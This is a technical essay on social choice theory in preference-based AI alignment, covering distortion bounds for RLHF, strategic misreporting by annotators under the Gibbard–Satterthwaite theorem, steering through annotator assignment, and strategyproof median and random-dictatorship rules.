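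We can turn the opening example into a nearly worst case by setting η to 4. A quarter of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from A and 0.167 from every other response. Every pair then splits 50/50, even though average welfare is 0.25 for A and 0.125 for every other response. Because the comparisons don't distinguish A from the others, a rule can do no better than choose at random. With two responses, a random choice gives an average welfare of 0.1875, so the ratio of A's welfare to that average is 1.33. With a hundred responses, the random choice is nearly always wrong and the ratio is 1.98. Shrinking the minority and weakening the majority's preferences to keep the pairs evenly split raises the ratio to 2.07.

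More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because comparisons show how much people care only through their mistakes, since people make fewer of them when the stakes are high. In the classic theory, where people never make mistakes, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even rules that choose at random have a distortion that grows with the square root of the number of responses.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding one unit of utility to every response for every person would leave the comparisons unchanged, but it would raise the averages from 0.25 and 0.125 to 1.25 and 1.125, reducing their ratio from 2 to 1.11. Distortion is therefore better for comparing rules than for estimating how much harm a particular model does.

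Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the lower limit still holds if the developer chooses each question based on earlier answers or knows facts about users that are unrelated to their preferences. They find much better guarantees where people mostly agree on a favourite. Suppose η is 4.6, the best single response gives people 0.85 on average, and their personal favourites would give them 0.90. A policy that no alternative beats on average then loses at most 1.34 times the 0.05 gap between these averages, so its distortion is below 1.09.

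They also tested several methods on people's ratings of four coffees, measuring distortion separately for each group of drinkers. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.28 when everybody got the same policy and 1.08 when the policy could depend on a user's groups. Both are far from the worst values in the table, though choosing among four coffees is easier than choosing among all of a chatbot's possible responses.

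### The penalty and the sample of comparisons

The results for RLHF get much worse when the policy must stay close to a starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially in η. Here is a version of their construction with η = 10:

| Response | Utility for 1 person in 1,000 | Utility for everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
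| C | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both almost always lose. B wins 0.10% of its comparisons with C because it has a few devoted supporters, while A wins 0.06%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 73% of people prefer A to B.

This matters only when the policy can't give C. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and C almost never. A penalty of the right size lets the policy move freely between A and B but keeps it from reaching C. RLHF then moves to B, which has an average welfare of 0.001, although A has 0.1. The distortion is about 100, while the best rule guarantees a distortion of at most 5.

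Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of η, if the developer can also choose which responses to pair instead of drawing each independently. They apply this result to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, so in principle its top model could be far less useful on average than another on the list.

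These examples depend on a large mismatch. A and B make up nearly all of the starting model's output but only about one in a thousand of the responses in the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, proves that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch. For RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards, distortion is roughly proportional to η · B in a representative range of penalty strengths. Here B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the distribution of the starting model's output and that of the compared responses. When the comparisons come from the starting model itself, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

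The reply seems right about ordinary practice. Annotators usually compare samples from the model that the developer is about to train, so the distributions start out close. They differ more when a company reuses old comparisons or buys data made with other companies' models. Even if the distributions match perfectly, a loss proportional to η can remain, because the comparisons don't record how much people care.

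### Asking people for more

All these limits depend on the developer knowing very little about each person. Asking each person for slightly more information can remove some of the limits, though each proposal for doing this needs its own assumptions.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features, that everyone's weight vector has the same magnitude, and that people always choose the response they prefer. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to maximize average welfare.

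Suppose a developer asks people to compare pairs of responses whose differences in features point equally often in every direction. For each person, the developer adds up these differences, each taken from the rejected response to the chosen one. The parts at right angles to the person's weights cancel, so the sum points along those weights. The average over many people then points along the population's average weights, which is all the developer needs to rank responses by average welfare.

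This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the assumption of equal lengths rules out populations in which some people care more than others overall. If the lengths varied, the same calculation would still give everyone equal influence. Someone can still care more about a particular pair, but the developer learns this from how similar people answer other questions.

One comparison per person isn't enough for goals that involve fairness, because it can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The paper shows that with two comparisons per person, a developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences and so pursue any goal that depends on it. The amount of data needed to estimate any particular moment of the distribution, such as its variance, grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy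 required.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach a similar conclusion for people who make Bradley–Terry errors, in a paper subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, meaning preferences over three responses at once. Halpern and colleagues describe their model as linear too, and say the positive results need "mild structural conditions". According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), recent methods of this kind infer hidden user types while training a policy for each. Shirali and colleagues object that one such method, EM-DPO, is complex and lacks guarantees.

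A developer can also show people three responses and ask only for the best. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But nobody in this population would pick B as the best of the three, whereas a third of people would if all six rankings were equally common. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in their model of hidden utilities, best-of-three answers reveal essentially everything about the distribution, again under structural conditions. Without such conditions, these answers carry no more information than rankings, so they still wouldn't show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

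Response times might indicate strength of preference without any extra questions. In the opening example, the quarter who strongly prefer A would probably answer quickly, and the rest would hesitate. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues have developed methods that use such data. But other factors also affect response times. Long responses take longer to read, and annotators paid by the task have a reason to hurry.

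Some of these methods require knowing which answers came from the same person. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies what a developer can learn when every user's identity is known. If users' rewards are weighted sums of shared features that must be learned, the fastest learning is possible only when the users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change the best response. Disagreement helps because annotators who all care about the same things can't teach a model about anything else.

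A forced choice between two responses can also hide the fact that some people would have said "neither" or "it depends". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when an observed split reflects lasting differences between people and when it reflects the lack of these options. Allowing ties would help, with almost no extra effort.

### Whose preferences are stronger

If these assumptions hold, richer feedback makes average welfare identifiable, and the lower bound on distortion no longer applies. But collecting more answers isn't enough if the training method ignores who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove that even with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound still holds for every rule that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority. Standard RLHF without the penalty is such a rule. It pools the comparisons before fitting the scores,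 so it ignores which answers came from the same person.

Comparing one person's utility with another's remains a problem even with unlimited answers from everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's answers reveal only the product of η and the difference in utility. Gölz and colleagues assume that η is the same for everybody. If it isn't, a careful annotator (high η) who cares a little about a question can give the same answers as a careless one (low η) who cares a lot, and the method will treat them as caring equally.

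*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* gives everyone's weights the same length, so a person with mild views about everything counts as much as a person with passionate ones. A different assumption about length can favour a different response for the same population. More comparisons of the same kind can't settle which assumption is right, so the developer has to decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

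## Why honest feedback cannot be guaranteed in general

Asking annotators how much they value a response helps only if they answer truthfully, and they sometimes have a reason to lie. Suppose that, in the earlier example with five annotators, the three who like A best get a utility of 1 from A and 0.5 from B. The average utility is then 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, so a developer who averages the reported utilities chooses B. But if two of A's supporters report a utility of 0 for B, B's reported average falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses A, which gives each of the two a utility of 1 instead of 0.5.

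Rules that use only comparisons have the same weakness.

### A lie that pays

Three annotators rank four responses:

| Annotator | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Dora | A, B, C, D |
| Eli | B, A, C, D |
| Finn | B, A, D, C |

With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B gets 8 points, A gets 7, C gets 2 and D gets 1. Dora would rather have A, so she reports the ranking A, C, D, B. A still has 7 points, but B now has 6, and A wins. If annotators judge pairs instead of ranking, Dora has to lie about only two of her six comparisons, B against C and B against D, neither of which involves A.

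A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the same totals, but no finite scores are best here because everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Suppose annotators press the wrong button 5% of the time. A win probability of p then becomes 0.05 + 0.9p, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order. B leads A by 0.52 points if Dora intends to answer honestly, and A leads B by 0.37 if she lies. If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the four responses and β is 0.1, the trained model gives B more than 99% of the time in the first case and A about 98% of the time in the second.

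Siththaranjan and colleagues get the same effect from a small penalty on large scores, and conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport.

Eli and Finn can lie too. If both put A last, with Eli reporting B, C, D, A and Finn reporting B, D, C, A, then B wins again with 6 points. C has 5, D has 4 and A has 3. A finishes last, although all three annotators truly rank it first or second.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

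In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that switching to a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem covers rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, where people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Every such rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or is open to manipulation, meaning that somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

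One proof uses Arrow's theorem. To compare A with B, we can move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order between them, and see which one the rule chooses. If the rule is strategyproof, the order of the other options can't affect the result. Suppose Dora prefers A to B, and rearranging C and D in her ranking would change which of them wins. If her true order made B win, she would gain by submitting the order that made A win. The comparisons therefore satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also satisfy Arrow's other conditions, so there must be a dictator.

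With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the option one likes less can only help that option.

The impossibility result still applies when annotators submit comparisons or scores instead of complete rankings, as they usually do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a more general theorem about any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome without chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, somebody's best action depends on what the others do. An annotator in that position can't be sure that answering truthfully will best serve their own preferences.

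Neither version of the theorem says how often a profitable lie exists, or how hard it is to find.

### Rules that use chance

A policy assigns probabilities to responses, so developers can consider rules that involve chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the theorem to such rules. Each person submits a ranking without ties, and the rule assigns a probability to every option. The rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities fit their true one.

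Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule uses only one fixed person's ranking, and a duple rule chooses only between two fixed options. For example, a developer could draw one annotator's ranking at random and use the top response, or draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard calls both schemes unattractive. With Dora, Eli and Finn, drawing a ranking selects A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. Drawing a pair selects C one time in six, although everyone prefers both A and B to C.

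If there are at least three options and a strategyproof rule must never choose one that everyone likes less than another, the rule must be a lottery over dictators. Such a lottery can miss a compromise. Suppose everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, which they like almost as much. Everyone would rather have the second choice for certain than a random person's favourite, but the lottery never chooses it. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule must have a single dictator if it never produces a lottery that everyone likes less than some alternative.

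The theorem doesn't cover rules that use reported strengths of preference. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, noted that nobody had yet fully described the strategyproof rules of that kind.

### Strategic annotators in preference learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied these results to AI training. In their model, each of k annotators has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features. Each annotator receives a fixed list of pairs and makes Bradley–Terry errors when choosing between them. A strategic annotator picks false weights and answers every question as if they were true, in order to get more reward from the final policy. Claiming larger weights means answering more consistently, so annotators can exaggerate as well as reverse their preferences.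 (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule, one that votes on each issue separately, in a limit where annotators can change only the direction of their choices.)

They show that two methods designed for diverse annotators are open to manipulation. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes a cautious estimate of average welfare. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth, and two annotators, Paul and Rita, judge them. Paul cares only about detail and Rita only about warmth:

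| | Detail | Warmth | Reward to Paul | Reward to Rita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With plenty of honest data, the method chooses A, which has a total reward of 1, over B, which has 0.75. If Paul pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to him. The reported total for A falls to 0.5, so the method chooses B and Paul's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

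MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, can fall for the same lie. If Rita values detail and warmth equally, with a weight of one half on each, she gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. Honest answers lead to A, where the lower of the two rewards is 0.5. When Paul lies, the lower reported reward is 0 for A and 0.375 for B, so the method chooses B. (If the method can mix the two responses, it gives B four times in seven, and Paul still gains.)

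A single liar can also ruin the policy for everyone else. Here is a version of their example with eleven annotators, where nobody may claim a weight above 1:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| Weight for each of ten annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weight for Sam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight Sam claims | 0 | 0 | 1 |

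The total reward is almost 1 for A and 0.01 for B. When Sam falsely claims to care only about feature 3, which matters to nobody, B's reported total becomes slightly higher than A's. The method then switches to B, which gives Sam 0.01 and everyone else nothing. Lowering B's value on feature 2 can make the result arbitrarily bad.

The example depends on the method using reported strengths of preference without adjusting them. The ten honest annotators have such mild preferences that together they count for no more than the strongest preference one person can claim. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same length, Sam's lie would fail by about ten to one. But scaling doesn't make the method strategyproof. Paul's lie would still work, because B's reported total would be 0.53 and A's would be 0.5.

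### A loss that grows with the number of annotators

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, for some populations, a strategyproof method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has.

The proof turns voting problems into training problems. Each response has its own feature, so an annotator can rank the responses in any order. An annotator's favourite response gets a reward of 1, the second choice gets slightly less than 1, and the rest get almost 0.

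If the method doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities. The first is that the method always chooses the same annotator's favorite response. Suppose there are ten annotators, and this one ranks X first and Y second, while the other nine rank Y first and X last. The method chooses X, with an average reward of about 0.1, although Y would give almost 1. The second is that only two responses can ever win. If every annotator's top two choices are among the other responses, the average reward is close to 0. Four responses are enough for this part of the proof.

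For methods that use chance, the proof considers k annotators who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. The second choice has an average reward of almost 1, while each favourite averages only about 1/k. A lottery over dictators never selects the shared second choice, and a lottery over duple rules rarely selects it if enough other responses could have been the second choice instead.

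This second part has a gap because it assumes that all unilateral rules are dictatorial. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that a rule can select between one voter's top two choices by coin toss and still be strategyproof. In this construction, such a rule would choose the shared response half the time. With ten annotators, the average reward would be about 0.55, much higher than 0.1.

For rules that use only rankings, we can repair the argument by lengthening the list of responses, giving each annotator many private favourites and placing the shared response somewhere below them. A unilateral rule must divide its probability among the places in a ranking, so at least one of the top 100 places has an average probability of 1% or less. If we put the shared response in that place, and name the responses at random so that the rule can't favour it by name, the average reward is at most about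 0.11. Considering more places brings this bound as close to 1/k as we like. The proof remains incomplete for methods that combine chance with reported strengths of preference, because Gibbard's results on chance cover rankings or a finite set of possible reports, whereas annotators in this model can report any weights up to a limit.

### When the factor of k applies

Strategyproof methods that use chance need not lose a factor of k, the number of annotators, when there are fewer than k responses. Choosing uniformly at random among m responses is strategyproof because it ignores the annotators. If no reward is negative, it achieves at least 1/m of the best average welfare, since it picks the best response with probability 1/m. With four responses and 1,000 annotators, this guarantees a quarter of the optimum, while the theorem's limit would be a thousandth.

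The loss can also be limited to a factor of k by picking one of the k annotators at random and returning their favourite response. Each annotator then has at least a 1/k chance of getting their own favourite, so each expects at least 1/k of the value the best response would give them.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found better guarantees by assuming that everyone's utilities run from 0 for their least favourite option to 1 for their favourite. With three options and many voters, the best guarantee from a strategyproof rule that uses only rankings is between 61.6% and 64.1% of the optimum. A rule that uses one random voter's reported utilities guarantees more than 66%, but no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94%.

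When the number of options, m, is large, the recommended rule chooses uniformly among all of them three quarters of the time. Otherwise, it draws a random voter and chooses uniformly among that voter's √m favourites (rounded down). This guarantees 0.37/m^(3/4) of the optimum. With 10,000 options that is 0.037%, which is better than the 0.01% that a simple lottery guarantees under the earlier argument, but still too small to be useful in practice.

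A company that asks annotators to choose between four finished models has only four options, so 1/k is too pessimistic. If the company instead trains a policy that could produce any text, it has far more options than annotators, and the factor of k can apply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues specify in the abstract of the published version that this loss is a worst case. It arises in populations where each person's favourite response is worthless to everyone else. If 90% of annotators share a favourite that is also the best response on average, obeying a random annotator achieves at least 90% of the optimum. The paper also proposes a method based on medians that avoids the loss under extra assumptions.

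### Strategy, corruption and carelessness

Research on corrupted feedback usually assumes that an attacker can change a limited share of the data in any way. There may be far more strategic annotators than that, but they lie only when it gets them a policy they prefer. Protection against strategic annotators doesn't imply protection against attackers, or vice versa. For example, a dictatorial rule is strategyproof, but an attacker who changes the dictator's answers controls the result.

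The Borda count has the opposite strengths and weaknesses when the leader is well ahead. Suppose there are 1,000 people like each of Dora, Eli and Finn, so that B leads A by 8,000 points to 7,000. An attacker who could rewrite anyone's ranking would have to change 251 of the 3,000 rankings to put A first, so the rule withstands corruption of up to 8% of annotators. One strategic annotator can't change the winner either. But each person who tells Dora's lie takes two points from B, so A wins if 501 of the 1,000 people who agree with her coordinate to tell it. With thousands of annotators, manipulation therefore requires a close result or an organised group.

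Annotators may also answer carelessly because answering well takes effort. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model both effort and truthfulness in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. A careless annotator may not care what the policy does, so removing the reward for steering the policy wouldn't make that person try harder.

The argument that annotators will act strategically rests mainly on their incentives. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from the Borda count, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes a similar point, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators want to maximize their own reward. None of this shows that annotators lie to steer models. Paid annotators probably have little reason to, since each is one of many, rarely knows how the others answered, and may never use the model. Users who rate a system they rely on have a stronger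 motive, especially if they can coordinate.

Unreliable answers are better documented than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency in two datasets was systematically biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The paper attributes the bias to annotators who have no stable preference, although a bias in one direction could look like strategy.

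### Steering a model with honest answers

Even if every annotator is honest, whoever assigns the work can steer the model by choosing who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example with two annotators. Alice tends to label responses about health unsafe, and Bob tends to do the same for politics. If Alice is assigned a response about politics and Bob one about health, swapping their assignments makes an "unsafe" label more likely on both responses. Each annotator still judges one response, so an auditor who only counts judgments would not notice the change.

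The researchers tested this on existing datasets in which people had judged many items. They simulated different assignments by selecting from the recorded judgments. A simulated collector used people's past judgments and the content of the new items, but not the new judgments, to predict how each person would judge each item. It then chose the assignment with the highest predicted total. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic mix of judges for the chatbot data. The researchers then trained a model on the selected judgments and compared it with models trained on assignments that ignored past judgments.

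For judgments of chatbot safety, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe changed as follows:

| Data | People | Judgments per person | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, one split | 104 | 3 | +63 (48 to 77) |
| Smaller set, another split | 104 | 3 | +5 (0 to 13) |
| Larger set | 144 | 3 | +9 (5 to 13) |
| Larger set, more training items | 144 | 9 | +6 (−3 to 14) |

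The effect can reach 63 points, but another split of the same data produced a change of only 5 points. Assignments also matter when nobody is trying to steer the outcome. In the last row's setting, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions on average.

The researchers also used ratings of road hazards in videos from 48 people, who each judged 18 clips. Assignments chosen to raise the model's scores raised them by 3.6 points out of 100, and assignments chosen to lower them did so by 3.5. The 7.0-point gap between models steered up and down vanished when the researchers shuffled which past clips each person's unusual ratings belonged to. The collector needs to know what kind of content each person judges harshly, because knowing that someone is harsh about everything doesn't help when that person's workload is fixed.

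They also prove that in some populations, this kind of steering can produce any pattern of majorities. In the smallest case, 27 people rank three responses, and the majority on every pair is 15 to 12 and agrees with one overall ranking. Each person honestly judges one pair, with nine judges per pair. A collector who knows everybody's ranking can make each pair come out either 7 to 2 for the overall ranking or 6 to 3 against it. The collector could therefore reverse the whole ranking, or create a Condorcet cycle that doesn't exist in the population.

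Strategyproof rules don't stop a data collector from steering a model by choosing who judges which items, because the annotators aren't lying. Limiting the collector's choices helps more. When a public rule that didn't use past judgments set half of the video assignments, the gap between models steered up and down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 for one image model and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another. Requiring each person to judge a set number of clips from each of four content groups reduced the gap by about 1.6 points compared with arbitrary groups of the same sizes. A similar requirement showed no clear benefit on the chatbot data.

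## Settings in which honest feedback can be secured

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when people may rank three or more outcomes in any order and care only about the outcome. If either condition fails, honest reporting can be everyone's best strategy.

Suppose five annotators disagree only about how long a reply should be. Their ideal lengths are 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words, and each likes a reply less the further it is from their ideal. If the developer uses the mean, 200 words, the annotator who wants 400 can get it by claiming to want 1,400. If the developer uses the median, 150 words, the same claim changes nothing, because this annotator is already above the median. A claim below 150 would lower the median, taking it further from 400. The median is strategyproof here because preferences of this kind exclude many of the rankings that the theorem allows.

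*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, because they are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. Dora's lie in the previous section would fail against such a rule because two of the three annotators rank B first, so B beats every rival whatever Dora reports. But the theorem still applies to these rules when people can hold any ranking, since someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking to create a cycle.

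### A median for each feature

Responses differ in more than length, so Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to rewards that are weighted sums of many features. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's choices most probable.)

1. Fit separate weights for each annotator, using only that person's comparisons.
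2. Around each fit, mark out a region of weights that the data don't rule out. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's region and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives a whole set of medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

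Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mean is 0.2, so a method that uses the mean makes the model warmer. If the first annotator claims a weight of −1, the mean falls to −0.07 and the model becomes colder. The median is 0.3 in both cases.

The guarantee also assumes that the average features policies can achieve fill a hyperrectangle (a box with any number of dimensions). For example, a policy can be as detailed or as brief as possible whatever its level of warmth. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Because only the sign matters, the method in effect holds a separate two-option majority vote on each feature, and lying in such a vote never helps.

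Without the box, a median can be open to manipulation. In an earlier example, response A has 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, while response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth, so more detail means less warmth.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Tess | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
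| Median weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

The median weights favour A, but Nora prefers B. If she claims a weight of −1 on warmth, the median for warmth drops to 0, A's score falls to 0.25, and B wins. The populations behind the factor-k bound also violate the box assumption, because each response there had its own feature, so making one response more likely made others less likely.

Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate everyone's weights from noisy choices. With k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

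gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of average welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person halves the limit on what an annotator can gain by lying. The factor κ is large when an annotator's comparisons reveal little about some policy that a lie could bring about. Ordinary guarantees need good data only about the best policy, which κ* measures, but a liar might steer the model toward any policy. Annotators may still be tempted to exaggerate their weights without changing the signs, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't weaken their limit on the welfare loss.

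In the second bound, the √(d/k) term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more annotators join. The other term is estimation error, which grows with k. Ignoring κ*, the two are equal when n = k³, so 100 annotators would need to make a million comparisons each. This is probably too pessimistic, because the proof adds up every annotator's estimation error, but the median on any one feature can't move further than the largest single error.

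The √(d/k) term has a more serious problem. The proof in the March 2025 version of the paper assumes that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their mean, which isn't true of skewed populations. Suppose 80% of people have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 20% have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.12, so average welfare is highest when the feature is at its maximum. The median is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to its minimum, however many annotators there are. Using the median stops people from exaggerating because it leaves out how strongly they feel, but this also leaves out strong feelings that are reported honestly.

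### Voting on one query at a time

Nora wouldn't have needed to lie if the three annotators had voted directly on A and B, because Tess also prefers B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia, develops this idea for a model that chooses between two responses to each of many queries.

People's utilities are again weighted sums of features. The model's effect on everyone's welfare then fits into a single vector, its impact:

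impact = average over queries of (chance of giving the first response − ½) × (features of the first response − features of the second).

A person's welfare, relative to a model that picks responses by coin toss, is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

Suppose two queries are equally common. In both, the first response has one more unit of detail than the second. It is one unit less warm in query 1 and one unit warmer in query 2. A model that gives the first response 80% of the time in query 1 and 90% of the time in query 2 has an impact of

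½ × [0.3 × (1, −1) + 0.4 × (1, 1)] = (0.35, 0.05).

Paul, who cares only about detail, gains 0.35 over a coin toss, and Rita, who cares only about warmth, gains 0.05.

If the model can give each response any probability, the possible impacts fill a diamond with corners at 0.5 and −0.5 on each axis. With more queries and features the shape has more sides, but it is always convex, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. A model that computes its choices from a few weights can't set thousands of probabilities independently, but the main theorem shows that, with suitable weights, it can still produce any impact inside the shape exactly and get as close as one likes to any impact on the edge. Maximizing average welfare is therefore the standard problem of finding the point of a convex shape that lies furthest in one direction.

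The diamond isn't a box, since a model with the maximum of 0.5 on detail must have 0 on warmth. The guarantee for the median method therefore doesn't apply, but a separate vote on each query can still secure honest feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a voting rule is strategyproof if, for every query, switching a vote to a response never lowers the chance of giving it, and the rule always gives a response that everyone votes for. A person's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. Voting honestly on every query therefore makes each term, and so the sum, as large as that person can make it. Claiming stronger preferences has no effect, because the rule uses only the direction of each preference.

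A simple majority vote on each query can secure honest feedback without a dictator. The general theorem doesn't apply because it requires people to be able to rank whole policies in any order. This setting excludes some rankings, such as those of a person who wants a warm answer to query 2 only if the answer to query 1 is detailed.

### Random dictatorship and RLHF

Another rule of this kind is random dictatorship. For each query, it draws one person at random and gives the response that person prefers. Paul and Rita disagree about query 1 and agree about query 2, so if each is equally likely to be drawn, the model gives each response to query 1 half the time and always gives the first response to query 2. Its impact is (0.25, 0.25), halfway between the impacts of the models that Paul and Rita would each choose. A single model can have the same impact, or come as close to it as the developer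 likes, so the developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person and draw one every time.

Ordinary RLHF comes close to this rule under certain conditions. When the logistic loss is at its minimum, the fit satisfies, for every feature,

average over queries of (observed share − predicted share) × feature difference = 0.

Replacing the predicted shares with the observed ones therefore leaves the impact unchanged. If the model receives the same mix of queries in use as in training, and gives each response with its predicted probability, its effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it drew a random annotator for each query and copied that annotator's choice. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each is equally likely to judge any query, this procedure is random dictatorship. If some people judge certain queries more often than others do, the procedure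 is still a strategyproof vote on each query, but the votes have unequal weights, which depend on how whoever assigns the work distributes it.

This result is compatible with the finding that annotators can manipulate RLHF, because the two make different assumptions. Real annotators aren't perfectly consistent. An annotator who values one response 1 point above another chooses it 73% of the time, and can raise this to 95% by answering as if the difference were 3 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy, exaggerating always benefits the annotator a little and exaggerating more always benefits them more, so no report is optimal. The possible gain shrinks quickly as annotators become more decisive. An annotator whose true difference is 4 points already chooses the preferred response 98% of the time when answering honestly. Exaggerating in this sense means picking the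 preferred response every time, which few developers would call dishonest.

Dora's lie worked because the model in that example chose among all four responses at once and nearly always gave the highest-scoring one, so she only had to push B below A. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model chooses between two responses at a time, giving each in proportion to its predicted support. There, Dora's lie would make the model give C and D more often in place of B, a change she dislikes, and wouldn't make it give A any more often. Developers usually train a policy to favour high-scoring responses strongly, so the reassuring result probably describes the reward model's predictions better than the policy that people use.

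### What strategyproofness costs

A vote that ignores strength of preference can reduce average welfare. Suppose nine people prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit and a tenth prefers the second by 10. Always giving the second response raises average welfare by 0.05 relative to a coin toss. Random dictatorship gives it only 10% of the time, which lowers average welfare by 0.04. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever chance a random dictatorship gives each person, its share of the best average welfare can be arbitrarily small in some populations, unless only one person's welfare counts. The earlier guarantee that a random annotator's favourite achieves at least 1/k of the optimum doesn't apply here, because it assumed that no response had negative value, and welfare measured from a coin toss can be negative.

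The researchers estimated the loss on four sets of real choices. The kidney data contain choices about which of two patients should get a transplant. In the food data, 19 people connected with the charity programme 412 Food Rescue chose which recipient should get a donation. Moral Machine is a large online survey of trolley problems, in which people decide which of two groups a vehicle should spare. The fourth set comes from Community Alignment, the dataset of language-model responses, and covers the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons.

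| Data | Features | Average size of the majority | Average welfare lost by random dictatorship | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

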